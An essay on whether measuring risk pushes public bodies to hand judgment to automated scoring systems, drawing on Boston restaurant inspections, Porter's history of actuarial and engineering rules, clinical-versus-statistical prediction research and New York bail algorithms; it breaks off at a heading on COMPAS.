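# Delegation of judgment to automated systems in technocratic risk management

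## Judgment, measurement and the claim that one displaces the other

Health inspectorates, welfare offices and other public bodies accountable for harm now often use software to help decide whom to inspect, pay or investigate. Philosophers, lawyers and social scientists disagree about how this affects human judgment. Many critics object to technocracy, a form of government in which technical experts decide policy, rather than the public through debate or elections. They argue that the pursuit of safety drives the change, because an institution that must prevent harm starts by measuring it and ends up letting machines decide. Defenders of statistical decision-making reply that formulas often predict harm better than officials do. The dispute is partly empirical, about whether measurement has this effect, and partly moral, about whether delegating decisions to machines is wrong.

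Restaurant inspection in Boston shows the change on a small scale. The city employed 20 to 30 health inspectors and aimed to visit every restaurant twice a year, but the inspectors often ran out of time, so they chose for themselves where to go first. *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019) describes another method, which the city tried for eight weeks in early 2016. The head inspector asked each inspector to rank the restaurants in his or her ward by how soon they needed a visit. The researchers added two computer rankings, one based on the average number of violations in a restaurant's past inspections and the other on a machine-learning model that combined past violations with data from the review site Yelp. Each inspector then received a list that mixed the top fifteen from all three rankings in random order.

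Judgment is reaching a decision by weighing the particulars of a case where no rule settles the answer. An inspector uses judgment when she puts a restaurant first because the kitchen has a new owner and the last visit left a bad impression. Calculation is applying a fully specified procedure to given inputs, such as averaging each restaurant's past violations. Anyone who averages the same records gets the same ranking. Discretion is an official's recognised power to choose among lawful outcomes in a case. An official can have discretion without exercising judgment, for example by choosing to follow a formula exactly. Boston's inspectors kept their discretion throughout the trial.

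The computer rankings also needed quantification, which means turning a matter into numbers so that cases can be compared, added up or ranked. Boston gave a weight of 1 to minor violations such as standing water, 2 to critical ones such as fruit flies, and 5 to those most likely to make people ill, such as poor refrigeration. On this scale, five cases of standing water equal one case of poor refrigeration. Risk is a possible harm, described by how likely it is and how bad it would be. The weights stand in for how bad the harm would be, and past violations are a rough guide to how likely it is, but neither measures how many people actually fall ill.

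The computer rankings did better by the city's measure. Restaurants from the inspectors' rankings had 8.19 weighted violations on average, while those from the simple average had about 4.0 more and those from the model about 4.5 more. The difference between the two computer methods was too small to distinguish from chance. The computer rankings also gave more prominence to restaurants serving ethnic cuisine and less to chains, which worries some inspection departments. Glaeser and colleagues caution that the inspectors were not necessarily deciding badly, since they may have had aims, such as fairness, that a count of violations leaves out. *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, the journal version of the study by Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, finds that other aims did explain part of the inspectors' choices, but that the inspectors did not serve those aims much better overall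 than the computer rankings did.

### From a score to a decision

A ranking only puts cases in order. To sort them into those that get a visit and those that do not, an institution needs a threshold, the score at which a system or an official must act. Suppose that a needless visit costs F, in wasted time and disturbance, and that a missed harm costs M. Let p be the probability that the kitchen is dangerous. A visit is needless with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of visiting is (1 − p)F. The expected cost of staying away is pM. Visiting is cheaper when

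(1 − p)F < pM, that is, when p > F/(F + M).

With F = 1 and M = 9 the threshold is 0.10. With M = 4 it is 0.20. A kitchen with a score of 0.15 falls between the two:

| | M = 9 | M = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Expected cost of a visit at p = 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Expected cost of staying away at p = 0.15 | 1.35 | 0.60 |
| Cheaper choice | visit | stay away |

The facts about the kitchen are the same across the columns. Only the ratio of M to F matters, and *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) explains that counting a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm means accepting four false alarms to avoid one miss.

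Medicine has used this kind of reasoning for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived the probabilities of disease at which a doctor should test or treat. A recent paper on donated kidneys, *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), applies the same formula to whether to keep an organ in the normal allocation sequence or route it outside. It tests seven cost ratios. As the ratio rises from 0.1 to 9, the threshold falls from 0.91 to 0.10.

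The simple formula assumes that correct decisions carry no loss, which is rarely true. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) show how to correct it with a medical example in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*. They assign a loss of 95 to an undetected disease, 15 to a detected and treated disease, 5 to an unneeded intervention, and 0 to rightly leaving a healthy patient alone. Missing the disease is therefore 95 − 15 = 80 worse than treating it, and the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), about 0.059, compared with 0.05 under the simple formula.

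This arithmetic does not supply the costs themselves. Inspection records can support the estimate of 0.15, but they cannot show how many wasted visits it is worth making to prevent one outbreak of food poisoning. In *Predicting Food Safety Compliance for Informed Food Outlet Inspections*, for example, a model for England and Wales found 84% of the non-compliant outlets in a test set of 92,595, but only about 27 of every 100 outlets it flagged were non-compliant. Whether 27 useful visits justify 73 needless ones is a question about values. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) reaches the same conclusion about thresholds in general, and adds that a decision-maker may have reasons to use a criterion other than expected cost, for example to give priority to the worst off.

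An inspector who judges case by case also trades misses against needless interventions, but can weigh them differently for a café next to a nursing home, whereas a threshold fixes the balance in advance for everyone. Every threshold t implies that a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a needless intervention. A cut-off of 0.5 therefore treats the two as equally bad, even if nobody intended that. Wynants and colleagues warn that people in medicine often set thresholds ad hoc, without stating how bad they assume each error to be. A fixed ratio does have the advantage that outsiders can dispute it once an institution publishes it, which they can hardly do with an inspector's hunch.

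It therefore matters who chooses the ratio. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) says that the doctor, judge or manager who relies on a system should at least know what choices its designers built in. The accounting scholar Michael Power describes a more demanding view in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004). He reports that critics had argued for years that scientific experts alone should not decide which risks the public accepts, because such decisions spread harm unevenly and much of the science is uncertain. On this view, a score on its own does not amount to technocracy, since an elected council could debate the ratio and leave the estimate of p to statisticians.

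### Advice, defaults and binding outputs

Delegation means giving a system the task of deciding, and institutions do it to very different degrees. The weakest form is advice. The Food Standards Agency's *Food Hygiene Rating Scheme* record describes a British tool, at the pilot stage in 2022, that predicted hygiene ratings for food businesses awaiting a first inspection. Officers had previously weighed factors such as the type of food, the operator's history and whether a business served vulnerable groups. They were now to combine the prediction with their own knowledge of local businesses, and the agency told local authorities never to rely on the prediction alone.

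A default goes further, because the output stands unless somebody changes it. Boston's lists came close to this, since restaurants that an inspector skipped went onto the next list ahead of the new names. The strongest form is a binding output, as when a welfare office's software stops a payment once a score passes the threshold and no official can prevent it. A binding output removes the override, which is a person's power to replace a system's output with a different decision. When software wholly or mainly makes decisions about people, this is usually called automated decision-making.

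An automated system can have less or more influence in practice than the official arrangement gives it. Boston's inspectors visited 61% of the restaurants near the top of their own rankings but only 31% and 32% of those near the top of the two computer rankings, so the default worked more like advice that they often declined. But if an overworked benefits officer accepts every recommendation, a claimant has no more chance of a different answer than under a binding rule. An officer who checks a good prediction and agrees with it leaves the same record as one who no longer checks, so counting overrides cannot distinguish the two. Telling them apart requires cases where the output is wrong and other evidence shows it. The tendency to accept the output even then is called automation bias.

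### The causal claim

The causal claim is that pursuing safety through measurement pushes institutions to delegate judgment to automated systems. It has four steps:

1. An institution answerable for harm measures it.
2. The measure becomes a fixed rule.
3. Software runs the rule.
4. Officials lose the power or the habit of departing from the output.

Evidence for one step is not evidence for the next, and the chain can stop anywhere.

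The best-known argument for the first step concerns blame. Power separates primary risks, such as a false set of accounts, from secondary risks, such as the damage to an auditor's reputation when the falsehood comes out. He argues that professions, insurers and governments, whose job is to handle primary risks for others, increasingly manage the secondary risks to themselves. Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell (2006) argue similarly in *A theory of risk colonization* that pressure on regulators to be transparent and accountable exposes the limits of what regulation can achieve, and that regulators can manage this exposure by describing their work in terms of risk. Power notes that some regulators now state openly that things can go wrong and that they cannot answer for every failure. Both works offer an explanation of a trend more than a test of it, and Power calls his opening review of accountancy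 magazines impressionistic.

Blame can also change the threshold. Suppose a missed harm is a loss of 4 to the public but 9 to the agency, because its managers count the scandal, while a needless visit is a loss of 1 to both. The agency will then act on the case with a score of 0.15, although the public would lose less on average if it left the case alone. In a benefits office, blame may disadvantage claimants if a fraudulent payment embarrasses the office but a wrongly stopped one hurts only the person who needed it.

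The second step is plausible because a fixed rule makes officials consistent and lets them cite it when a decision goes wrong. The historian Theodore Porter has traced this use of numbers to nineteenth-century engineers and actuaries. The Food Standards Agency gave consistency as one reason for its tool, which was meant to offer a standard method because each local authority had its own way of choosing whom to inspect.

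Once a rule is complete, a clerk or a computer can apply it. *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* argues that algorithms now do much of the classifying that bureaucracies once did on paper, partly replacing the older procedures and partly running on top of them. With machine learning, the third step no longer requires an official to write down how much each item should count. The British tool drew on about 120 kinds of data, and its rule came from fitting a model to past ratings.

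Food inspection gives little support to the fourth step. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* reports interviews with 55 inspection departments, some of which had tried data-driven lists. All of them left inspectors considerable authority over where to go. *Algorithm to suggest food inspections abandoned* (2024) reports that the British tool was dropped. Its designers had listed automation bias among its risks. However, inspectors may be unusually well placed to resist, because they know their districts and see the kitchens for themselves, unlike an official who processes benefit claims at a desk.

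Automation can also be explained without the pursuit of safety. Software may spread because it costs less than staff, because it works through backlogs faster, or because it predicts better, as comparisons of statistical formulas with experts have suggested since the 1950s. The British agency mostly gave reasons of this kind, citing a surge in new registrations during the pandemic, a growing number of uninspected businesses and a shortage of resources. But it also warned that a lasting backlog could weaken consumer protection, so safety and efficiency were hard to separate even in its own account.

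In *Persons Without Qualities*, a journal issue they edited, Davis and Scherz (2019) make the strongest version of the causal claim. They argue that usefulness cannot explain the enthusiasm for algorithms, which comes from a much older commitment to certainty and "objective" knowledge. This claim is stronger than the four steps require, since an institution could follow all four out of fear of blame, without any such commitment. Supporting it would require finding institutions that adopt and keep scores that save neither money nor time and predict no better than the staff. Boston is a poor example because the scores there did predict better, and the inspectors still passed over most of the restaurants the computer had picked.

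### The normative claim

The normative claim, that such delegation is wrong or illegitimate even where the outputs are accurate, does not depend on the causal claim. A welfare office might buy a binding scoring system purely to save on salaries. The pursuit of safety would have played no part in that decision, but if claimants have a right to have a person weigh their case, the office would still wrong them. Conversely, if fear of blame drove every food inspectorate to adopt a binding score, and fewer people fell ill as a result, the causal claim would be true, but somebody who cares only about preventing illness would have no reason to object.

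Writers on the subject often argue both that machine judgment has bad consequences and that people are owed a human decision. Davis and Scherz's issue includes a prediction that people who submit to machine judgment will lose the skills they need for unforeseen events, which would leave the world more fragile. Evidence could refute that prediction without refuting the second argument. According to Reading Religion's review, Scherz's later book on risk, *Tomorrow's Troubles*, traces the spread of probabilistic control to a search for total security, which he criticises on religious grounds. He still accepts estimates of risk, provided that people use them to aid deliberation and do not let them determine the decision. His position therefore allows advice but not binding outputs, and a default that officials can change but seldom do would be a hard case for it.

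## Numbers in place of officials' discretion, from the 1830s to the 1950s

Governments were replacing officials' discretion with fixed numerical rules long before they had computers. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995, reissued in 2020), the historian Theodore Porter argues that public bodies adopt strict quantification mainly because outsiders distrust their judgment. People expect an agency they distrust to show how it reached its answer, rather than letting it decide from experience as they would a trusted one. Porter's account differs from a common explanation, that administrators copied measurement from the natural sciences because it worked so well there.

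Porter uses "mechanical objectivity" to mean authority that comes from following impersonal rules rather than from trust in the person who decides. In a summary of the book for his university, he describes the use of rules "to confine and tame the personal and subjective". Even a rule that is a poor guide to the truth protects the official who follows it, because critics have to attack the rule or the figures instead of the official's motives.

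Experts who trust one another can do without this protection. *In Numbers We Trust* (1997), Jerome Ravetz's review of the book, cites Porter's example of high-energy physicists, who decide which results to believe partly by what they know of the people who produced them. In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), Porter argues that unwritten knowledge of this kind works best in close-knit groups, while explicit rules suit an audience of strangers. He points out that psychologists and medical researchers, not physicists, were the first to adopt formal statistical tests. The early users in psychology included parapsychologists, whose claims met with great suspicion. Porter grants that these fields also had good scientific reasons to use statistics, since they study populations.

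### British actuaries before Parliament

A life insurance company collects premiums for decades before it has to pay most of its claims, so it can hold plenty of cash and still owe more than it will ever have. To check whether it is solvent, an actuary estimates what its future claims are worth today, subtracts the value of future premiums and compares the result with the company's assets. The answer depends heavily on assumptions. A company that must pay £1,000 in twenty years needs about £554 today if its investments earn 3% a year, but only £377 if they earn 5%. If it has set aside £450, it is solvent at 5% and insolvent at 3%.

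Many British life insurers of the 1840s were unsound on any assumption. According to the *Encyclopedia of Actuarial Science*'s *History of Actuarial Profession* (2004), 47 companies registered provisionally in 1845 to sell life insurance, and none existed in 1887. In 1853 a select committee of the House of Commons examined how the government could tell sound companies from unsound ones. Experienced actuaries told the committee that no fixed procedure could do this. Surfing Complexity's *Book review* (2024) quotes Porter's account of their warning that state rules of calculation might produce "uniform errors". For example, if every company had to use the same death rates and those rates were too low, they would all charge too little. About ten years earlier, Charles Ansell had told another committee that the post of government actuary might go to a gifted young mathematician with no experience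 of insurance.

The actuaries offered their own reputations as the safeguard. Samuel Ingall told the 1853 committee that the best security for a company's accounts was the character of the people who gave them, and William Farr assured it that actuaries were gentlemen. According to Ravetz, the profession also wanted regulation to work through private understandings, and it argued that too much openness would alarm the public.

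Parliament distrusted the companies, but it did not force the actuaries to give up their discretion. The committee recommended one fixed rule, that a new company should have at least £10,000 of paid-up capital. This minimum did not rise with the number of policies the company sold, so someone still had to judge whether the company could pay what it had promised. None of this shows that the actuaries' judgment was better than a formula, since the witnesses had an interest in the answer and the companies that failed had also relied on someone's judgment.

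### French state engineers

The French state organised its engineers in permanent corps. HET Website's *The French Engineering Tradition* describes a competitive entrance examination as early as 1690 for a military corps that later took on civil works. By the nineteenth century, state engineers were planning roads, bridges and canals and helping to decide which railways the government should fund. Some made lasting contributions to economics while doing this work.

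Their calculations were open to dispute. Suppose that sending a ton of goods by road costs 10 francs, that a new canal would cut this to 4, and that traffic would grow from 1,000 tons a year to 3,000. Multiplying the saving of 6 francs by all 3,000 tons gives a yearly benefit of 18,000 francs. The engineer Jules Dupuit explained in 1844 why this is too high. People who send goods only after the price falls were unwilling to pay 10 francs, so they gain less than 6. If they gain 3 francs a ton on average, the benefit is 6,000 francs on the old traffic and 6,000 on the new, or 12,000 in all. A canal that costs 15,000 francs a year would therefore be worth building under the first method but not the second.

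The engineers could argue about such questions among themselves. Livingstone's *Why We Trust Numbers More Than People* mentions their debates over how to estimate freight and passenger traffic. Hagendijk's 1999 review essay reports that they faced the same pressure as the British actuaries to turn their judgments into rules. Porter argues that they were able to resist it because they were a professional elite inside a centralised state. A town that lost a railway might well distrust the engineers, but it had little power to make them commit to one method, so they kept their discretion and used numbers to inform it.

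This arrangement lasted. *French engineers and social thought, 18th–20th centuries* (Picon 2007) traces technocratic ideals among French engineers from the first state corps in the seventeenth century to the founding of the Fifth Republic in 1958, when the engineers embraced those ideals enthusiastically. The French case also suggests that having a technique is not enough to make an institution bind itself to it, since Dupuit had a sophisticated measure of benefits nearly a century before American engineers began to standardise theirs.

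### The US Army Corps of Engineers

The Army Corps of Engineers plans and builds flood defences and navigation works in the United States. According to Porter's chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, people in the early twentieth century usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone. The members of Congress who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts, so they seldom asked hard questions about the calculations.

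The Flood Control Act of 1936 legally required a comparison of costs and benefits, allowing federal flood-control projects if the benefits, "to whomsoever they may accrue", exceeded the estimated costs. According to the National Academies' *New Directions in Water Resources Planning for the U.S. Army Corps* (1999), the Corps developed its procedures for the comparison in the same decade. Porter finds that the law did not change the agency's practice abruptly. The methods became detailed only from about 1940, as opponents challenged the numbers.

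Private electricity utilities and railway companies were among those opponents. The utilities regarded power from public dams as unfair competition, and they accused the Corps of exaggerating the power's value by ignoring how demand varies over the day. The railways made similar complaints about waterways that would take their freight. Both sent representatives to congressional hearings, where they made the Corps explain its sampling methods, traffic forecasts and interest rates. They lost most of these fights, but Porter argues that their questions made it very hard for the agency to defend its discretion. Congress mostly provided the forum, since its committees generally remained friendly to the Corps.

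Rival agencies did more damage. Both the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams in the western states, wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the choice was to depend on whether irrigation or flood control would bring the greater benefit. But the same reservoir can hold back floodwater in spring and release it to farms in summer, so the agencies could argue over how much of its value belonged to each purpose. They used different methods and got contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps, President Franklin Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the open fight lasted more than a decade.

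The agencies then tried to agree on common methods. When negotiation failed, they turned to economic theory to settle their differences. Porter (2007), in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem of Distrust*, stresses that engineers were practising cost-benefit analysis before economists joined in. The Bureau of the Budget, and later the courts, pressed for uniform rules. In 1950 a committee of the federal agencies issued a common manual for measuring costs and benefits.

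The Corps lost much of its open discretion, but its engineers still made choices that affected the result. According to Surfing Complexity, the figures remained negotiable and shifted with political pressure. The engineers also had a say in which solutions to compare, which mattered because a benefit-cost ratio above 1 shows that a dam is worth more than it costs, not that it is better than moving the houses. According to a later review by the National Academies, the Corps could propose moving people off floodplains from 1938, but for decades it concentrated on controlling the water.

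Critics on the left have often called cost-benefit analysis technocratic. Porter thinks they are partly right, because its users meant it to limit or bypass public debate. But he argues that it gave economists influence only because people assumed the rules, not the economists, produced the answer. The French engineers came closer to technocracy than the Corps did, and they relied less on fixed rules.

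### Max Weber's explanation from efficiency

The German sociologist Max Weber had given an older explanation of why officials follow rules. In *Economy and Society*, published after he died in 1920, he describes bureaucracy as administration by calculable rules applied "without regard for persons". He argues that it is faster, more precise and cheaper than earlier kinds of administration, much as a factory is compared with a workshop. It also suits a market economy, because businesses need to know in advance how an office will treat them, and officials who ignore their own likes and dislikes are easier to predict.

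Weber uses "calculable" to mean predictable, a broader idea than calculation. A Weberian official may weigh ends against means, as long as he can give reasons. But Weber thought a thoroughly bureaucratic legal system would come close to calculation. He pictured a judge who works like a slot machine, with documents and fees going in at the top and a verdict coming out at the bottom, and he noted that lawyers of his day angrily rejected the comparison.

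If Weber is right, strict rules should appear wherever an office processes many similar cases and rules make the work cheaper or more reliable. If Porter is right, they should appear where officials cannot resist powerful outsiders who distrust them, even if the rules slow the work.

### Whether the cases can separate distrust from efficiency

The timing at the Corps supports Porter's argument. Its engineers already knew how to compare costs and benefits, and the law had required them to do so since 1936, yet they detailed their methods only when opponents challenged them. The new rules also did not obviously save labour, since the agencies had to recruit economists to apply them.

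But the workload grew in the same period. The laws of the 1930s greatly expanded federal spending on water projects, and Porter himself says that the extra money attracted more opposition. Caseload and distrust rose together, and we cannot tell from one agency's history which mattered more. The Kings River dispute suggests another cause, the need for coordination. Even if the Corps and the Bureau had trusted each other, they would have needed a common method once the choice between them depended on comparing their figures.

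The contrast between countries has a different weakness, which is that distrust alone does not produce strict rules. Parliament had good reason to distrust British insurers, yet the actuaries kept their discretion. Porter's explanation works only if the officials or experts are also too weak to resist. He applies it to American accountants, whose leaders argued in the 1920s and 1930s, much as the actuaries had, that figures mislead without expert interpretation. They largely lost, and the profession had to set up its own standards board to stop the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, from dictating everything.

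In explaining this defeat, Porter suggests that we might define an elite as those entitled to exercise discretion over public matters. Elites would then keep their discretion by definition, and no case could count against the theory. Testing it requires a separate measure of standing, such as how many rivals can force a body to answer questions. The French engineers and the Corps differ in this respect, which supports Porter's theory, but they also differ in country, century and legal system. Better evidence would come from comparing agencies of the same kind in one country, some with growing caseloads but no powerful critics and others with powerful critics but steady caseloads. If only the agencies with powerful critics adopted strict rules, efficiency would be a poor explanation for the rules.

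Porter uses distrust to explain why accountants had to rely on standardised numbers and keep their opinions out of published accounts. He says distrust is not needed to explain why they use numbers at all, since they deal with money.

### Favouritism and the value of rules

A public body can adopt a rule because outsiders distrust its judgment, and their distrust can be justified. Porter's example is income tax. Nobody has found a formula for what each person ought to pay. But if the law just asked people to contribute a fair share, they would emphasise their hardships, and if experts set each bill as they saw fit, taxpayers would soon suspect them of abusing their power. A detailed tax code is clumsy, but it gives people with the same income and circumstances reason to expect the same bill.

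Water projects raised a similar problem. Before the rules became strict, a district with a well-placed representative had a better chance of getting a dam. According to Porter's chapter, the agencies introduced cost-benefit methods partly to give the public evidence of fairness. Weber, too, linked bureaucracy to democratic demands for equality before the law and to hostility towards privilege, so his explanation, like Porter's, does not rest on efficiency alone.

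Ravetz praises Porter's book and does not dispute its main argument, but he warns against concluding that either judgment or calculation is safe. He blames Britain's epidemic of mad cow disease largely on government complacency, including the failure to create a database of affected cattle. He connects this complacency with the closed, informal style of regulation that the actuaries had defended. He is equally critical of calculations that hide how uncertain their inputs are, citing the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s. Livingstone worries, on moral grounds, that people suppress human agency when they mechanise judgment. This worry is strongest where a rule fits a case badly, because a rule that stops an official from favouring a friend also stops him from helping someone whose circumstances its drafters did not foresee.

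### The steps of the causal claim

This history gives the most support to the step from a measure to a fixed rule. The Corps had long estimated benefits and costs, and its estimates became strict rules under attack from outside. British actuaries and French engineers calculated for decades without accepting a uniform method, so the step is not automatic.

The evidence gives less support to the idea that safety drives the process. Governments did respond to serious harms, such as floods and insurance failures, by asking for numbers. But the companies and agencies that attacked the Corps were mostly defending their business or jurisdiction, and the cost-benefit test applied to irrigation and navigation as well as flood control. A body that has to justify its spending may therefore face the same pressure to rely on numbers as one that has to prevent harm.

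The evidence is mixed on whether officials lose the power to depart from the result. After 1936 the Corps needed a benefit-cost ratio above 1 before Congress could authorise a flood-control project, but Congress could still refuse a project that passed. The engineers could also influence the ratio through their forecasts and assumptions, which a clerk applying a finished formula could not do. Officials had begun to give up open discretion before any computer could take over their decisions, but people rather than machines applied the rules throughout the period, so this history cannot show that strict rules lead to automation.

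## Statistical prediction against expert judgment, 1954 to today

Porter traces strict rules to outsiders' distrust of officials, which leaves open whether the officials were good at their jobs. Since the 1920s, researchers have tested this by comparing experts' predictions with those of simple formulas, and the formulas have usually done as well or better. This finding is the strongest argument for delegation because it applies even to honest, experienced officials whom everybody trusts.

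One of the first comparisons was the sociologist Ernest Burgess's study of 3,000 paroled prisoners, which the Illinois parole board published in 1928. Burgess listed 21 factors, such as age, type of crime and number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable in each case. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the psychiatrists were slightly better at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, while the count gave a prediction for every prisoner.

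### Meehl and the broken leg

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies to compare two ways of combining facts about a person. In the clinical method an expert draws a conclusion from the facts, and in the statistical method an equation or table turns them into a prediction. Either method can use facts supplied by an expert. For example, a 1941 scale for predicting how schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock therapy used 30 ratings by psychiatrists, some quite impressionistic. It correctly identified 85% of the patients who did not improve, whereas the psychiatric staff identified 49%.

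Meehl found about 20 comparisons and scored one for the clinicians. Grove and Meehl say it should have counted as a tie, which means the clinicians won none.

Meehl thought that experts should sometimes overrule the formula. He imagined an equation that uses a professor's age, field and personality to predict that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. A colleague who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the equation. The injury is easy to verify and almost certain to keep him at home, but it is too rare for anyone to have included it in the equation.

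But experts may override a formula on evidence much weaker than a broken leg. In a yes-or-no prediction, an override is right only if the formula is wrong. Suppose a formula is right in 80 of 100 parole cases and an official overrides it in 20. If the formula was right in 14 of those 20, she corrects 6 errors and makes 14 new ones, so accuracy falls from 80% to 72%. She improves on the formula only if she is right in more than half of the cases she changes.

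*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is the largest review of this evidence, covering 136 studies of health and human behaviour, from medical diagnosis to success in training. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the experts. The formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%.

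In Grove and Meehl's count of the same studies, formulas won 64, experts won 8, and the other 64 were roughly equal. A win required a gap about as large as that between 50% and 60% of predictions correct. Grove and Meehl hoped to find areas in which experts excel, but the eight studies that favored experts had no profession or subject in common. More training and experience made little difference.

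In most of the studies, the experts had all the information used in the formula and more, which gave them an advantage. But nearly half of the results were ties, and Grove and Meehl count these in the formula's favour because it usually costs less, not because it was more accurate. They also left out some comparisons in which experts could decline to predict and the formula could not. Excluding these made the test of accuracy fairer, but it may be useful for an official to recognise when the evidence is too thin to make a prediction.

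### Why crude formulas do well

A linear model multiplies each factor by a weight and adds up the results. Statisticians normally choose the weights that best fit past cases. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) showed that even much cruder weights can predict better than experts. Dawes put all the factors on a common scale, so that a test score of 700 would not outweigh a grade average of 3.5, and then gave them equal weight.

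The table shows three of his comparisons. The figures are correlations between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The "model of the judges" is an equation fitted to the experts' predictions. The last column shows the correlations for fitted weights when tested on new cases.

| Prediction | Judges | Model of the judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
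|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' first-year grades, Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students, Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The judges came last in every row, although the 0.19 for Oregon's admissions committee is based on only 23 students. Equal weights work partly because the exact weights matter less than people expect. Suppose two unrelated factors, X and Y, each have a variance of 1. The formula X + 2Y gives Y twice the weight of X, and 2X + Y does the reverse. Their covariance is 2 + 2 = 4 and each has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, so they correlate at 4/5, or 0.80, and will put most people in a similar order.

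Fitted weights also pick up chance patterns in the sample. Dawes estimates that they need as many as 15 or 20 cases per factor before they beat equal weights on new cases. The results in the table fit this estimate. Fitted weights did best in the diagnosis study, which had 861 patients and 11 factors, while equal weights did best in the Illinois study, which had 90 students and 10 factors.

Experts are still needed to choose the factors and to know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, recording features of each biopsy and then rating the overall severity of the disease. The severity ratings did not predict how long patients lived, but an equation using the features the doctors had recorded did. Kuncel (2013) similarly concludes from later reviews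 that people collect information well but combine it less well. The philosophers Bishop and Trout go further and argue that experts should sometimes hand their caseload to a formula simple enough for a clever eight-year-old, though they accept that finding such a formula takes expertise.

These results did not change practice quickly, which suggests that accuracy alone is not enough to make institutions delegate. Dawes knew of only four universities that used a linear model to select applicants, and all four used it just for the first screening. A veterans' hospital dropped a diagnostic formula because it made obvious errors, although no clinician had been shown to do better. When Dawes proposed a points system for cutting fellowships at Oregon in 1970, colleagues told him that human judgment could not be systematised. They adopted one six months later, after realising that they could not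 defend cuts based on intuition. The Oregon case fits Porter's argument that experts turn to quantitative rules when outsiders distrust their judgment.

### Noise

The model of the judges beat the judges in all three rows of the table, even though it was built only from their predictions. Dawes attributes this to the model applying the judges' usual policy the same way every time, whereas irrelevant details sway the judges. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) call this unwanted variation in judgment "noise", whether it occurs between people judging the same case or within one person at different times.

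Noise adds to error separately from bias, which is the average error in one direction. With squared errors,

mean squared error = bias² + noise²,

where noise is the standard deviation of the judgments. Suppose officials who estimate flood damage are 3 units too high on average, with a noise of 4. Their mean squared error is 9 + 16 = 25. A rule with the same bias and no noise would reduce it to 9. But a rule that is always 6 units too high has an error of 36, which is worse than the officials' error. This is the danger that the British actuaries had in mind when they warned Parliament about uniform errors.

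In one study, underwriters at an insurance company set premiums for identical cases. *How noisy is your company*, published by strategy+business, reports that the median difference between underwriters was 55%. In an interview reproduced by Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), Kahneman explains that the calculation divides the difference between two premiums by their average. If one underwriter charges $800 and another $1,400, the $600 difference is about 55% of the $1,100 average. Executives typically expected a difference of about 10%.

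An audit like this does not show which premium was right, and a company could remove all the noise by charging everyone the same premium. Still, customers who pay $1,400 because of who happened to handle their file have a complaint, even if the average premium is correct. The complaint is stronger against a court or a benefits office, because people cannot take their case elsewhere.

### Bail in New York

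Judges in New York City decide whether to release or detain people awaiting trial, and Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, explain that this depends on predicting whether a defendant would fail to appear in court. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, tested whether an algorithm could predict this better than judges. They used about 758,000 cases from 2008 to 2013 and gave the algorithm only information the judges also had at the hearing.

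The main obstacle was that nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed court if released. A judge might detain a man because he seems evasive, but his manner does not appear in the records. An algorithm that learns only from released defendants may wrongly predict that he would appear in court, because released defendants with similar records did.

The researchers dealt with this by comparing strict and lenient judges, since the courts assigned cases to them more or less at random. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The outcomes of those 90 defendants are known, and the researchers have the algorithm pick the 10 riskiest of them to detain as well. They then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 released by the strict judges, without having to guess how people in jail would have behaved.

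Court records cannot show how defendants whom even lenient judges detained would have behaved if released. To estimate the effect of a full policy change, Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that these defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records, then tested how much the results depended on this assumption. They estimated that their algorithm could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or detain up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing failures to appear. The earlier working paper by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) reports similar results in national data and suggests that judges go wrong partly by treating irrelevant details as informative.

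This is much stronger evidence than the older studies of student grades because the decisions were real and the stakes were high, but it comes from a simulation. In practice, judges would probably still be able to override the algorithm, and the gains would depend on how they did so. The mistakes may also be concentrated among some judges. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports a later estimate by Rambachan that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. The true share could be higher, but the estimate leaves open the possibility of replacing or retraining only the judges who predict badly.

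Kleinberg and colleagues also found that a rule could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities in detention, depending on how its designers build it. Leaving race out of the data is not enough, because a model trained on New York records can still treat Black defendants worse than white defendants who are equally likely to comply.

### COMPAS and the limits of prediction

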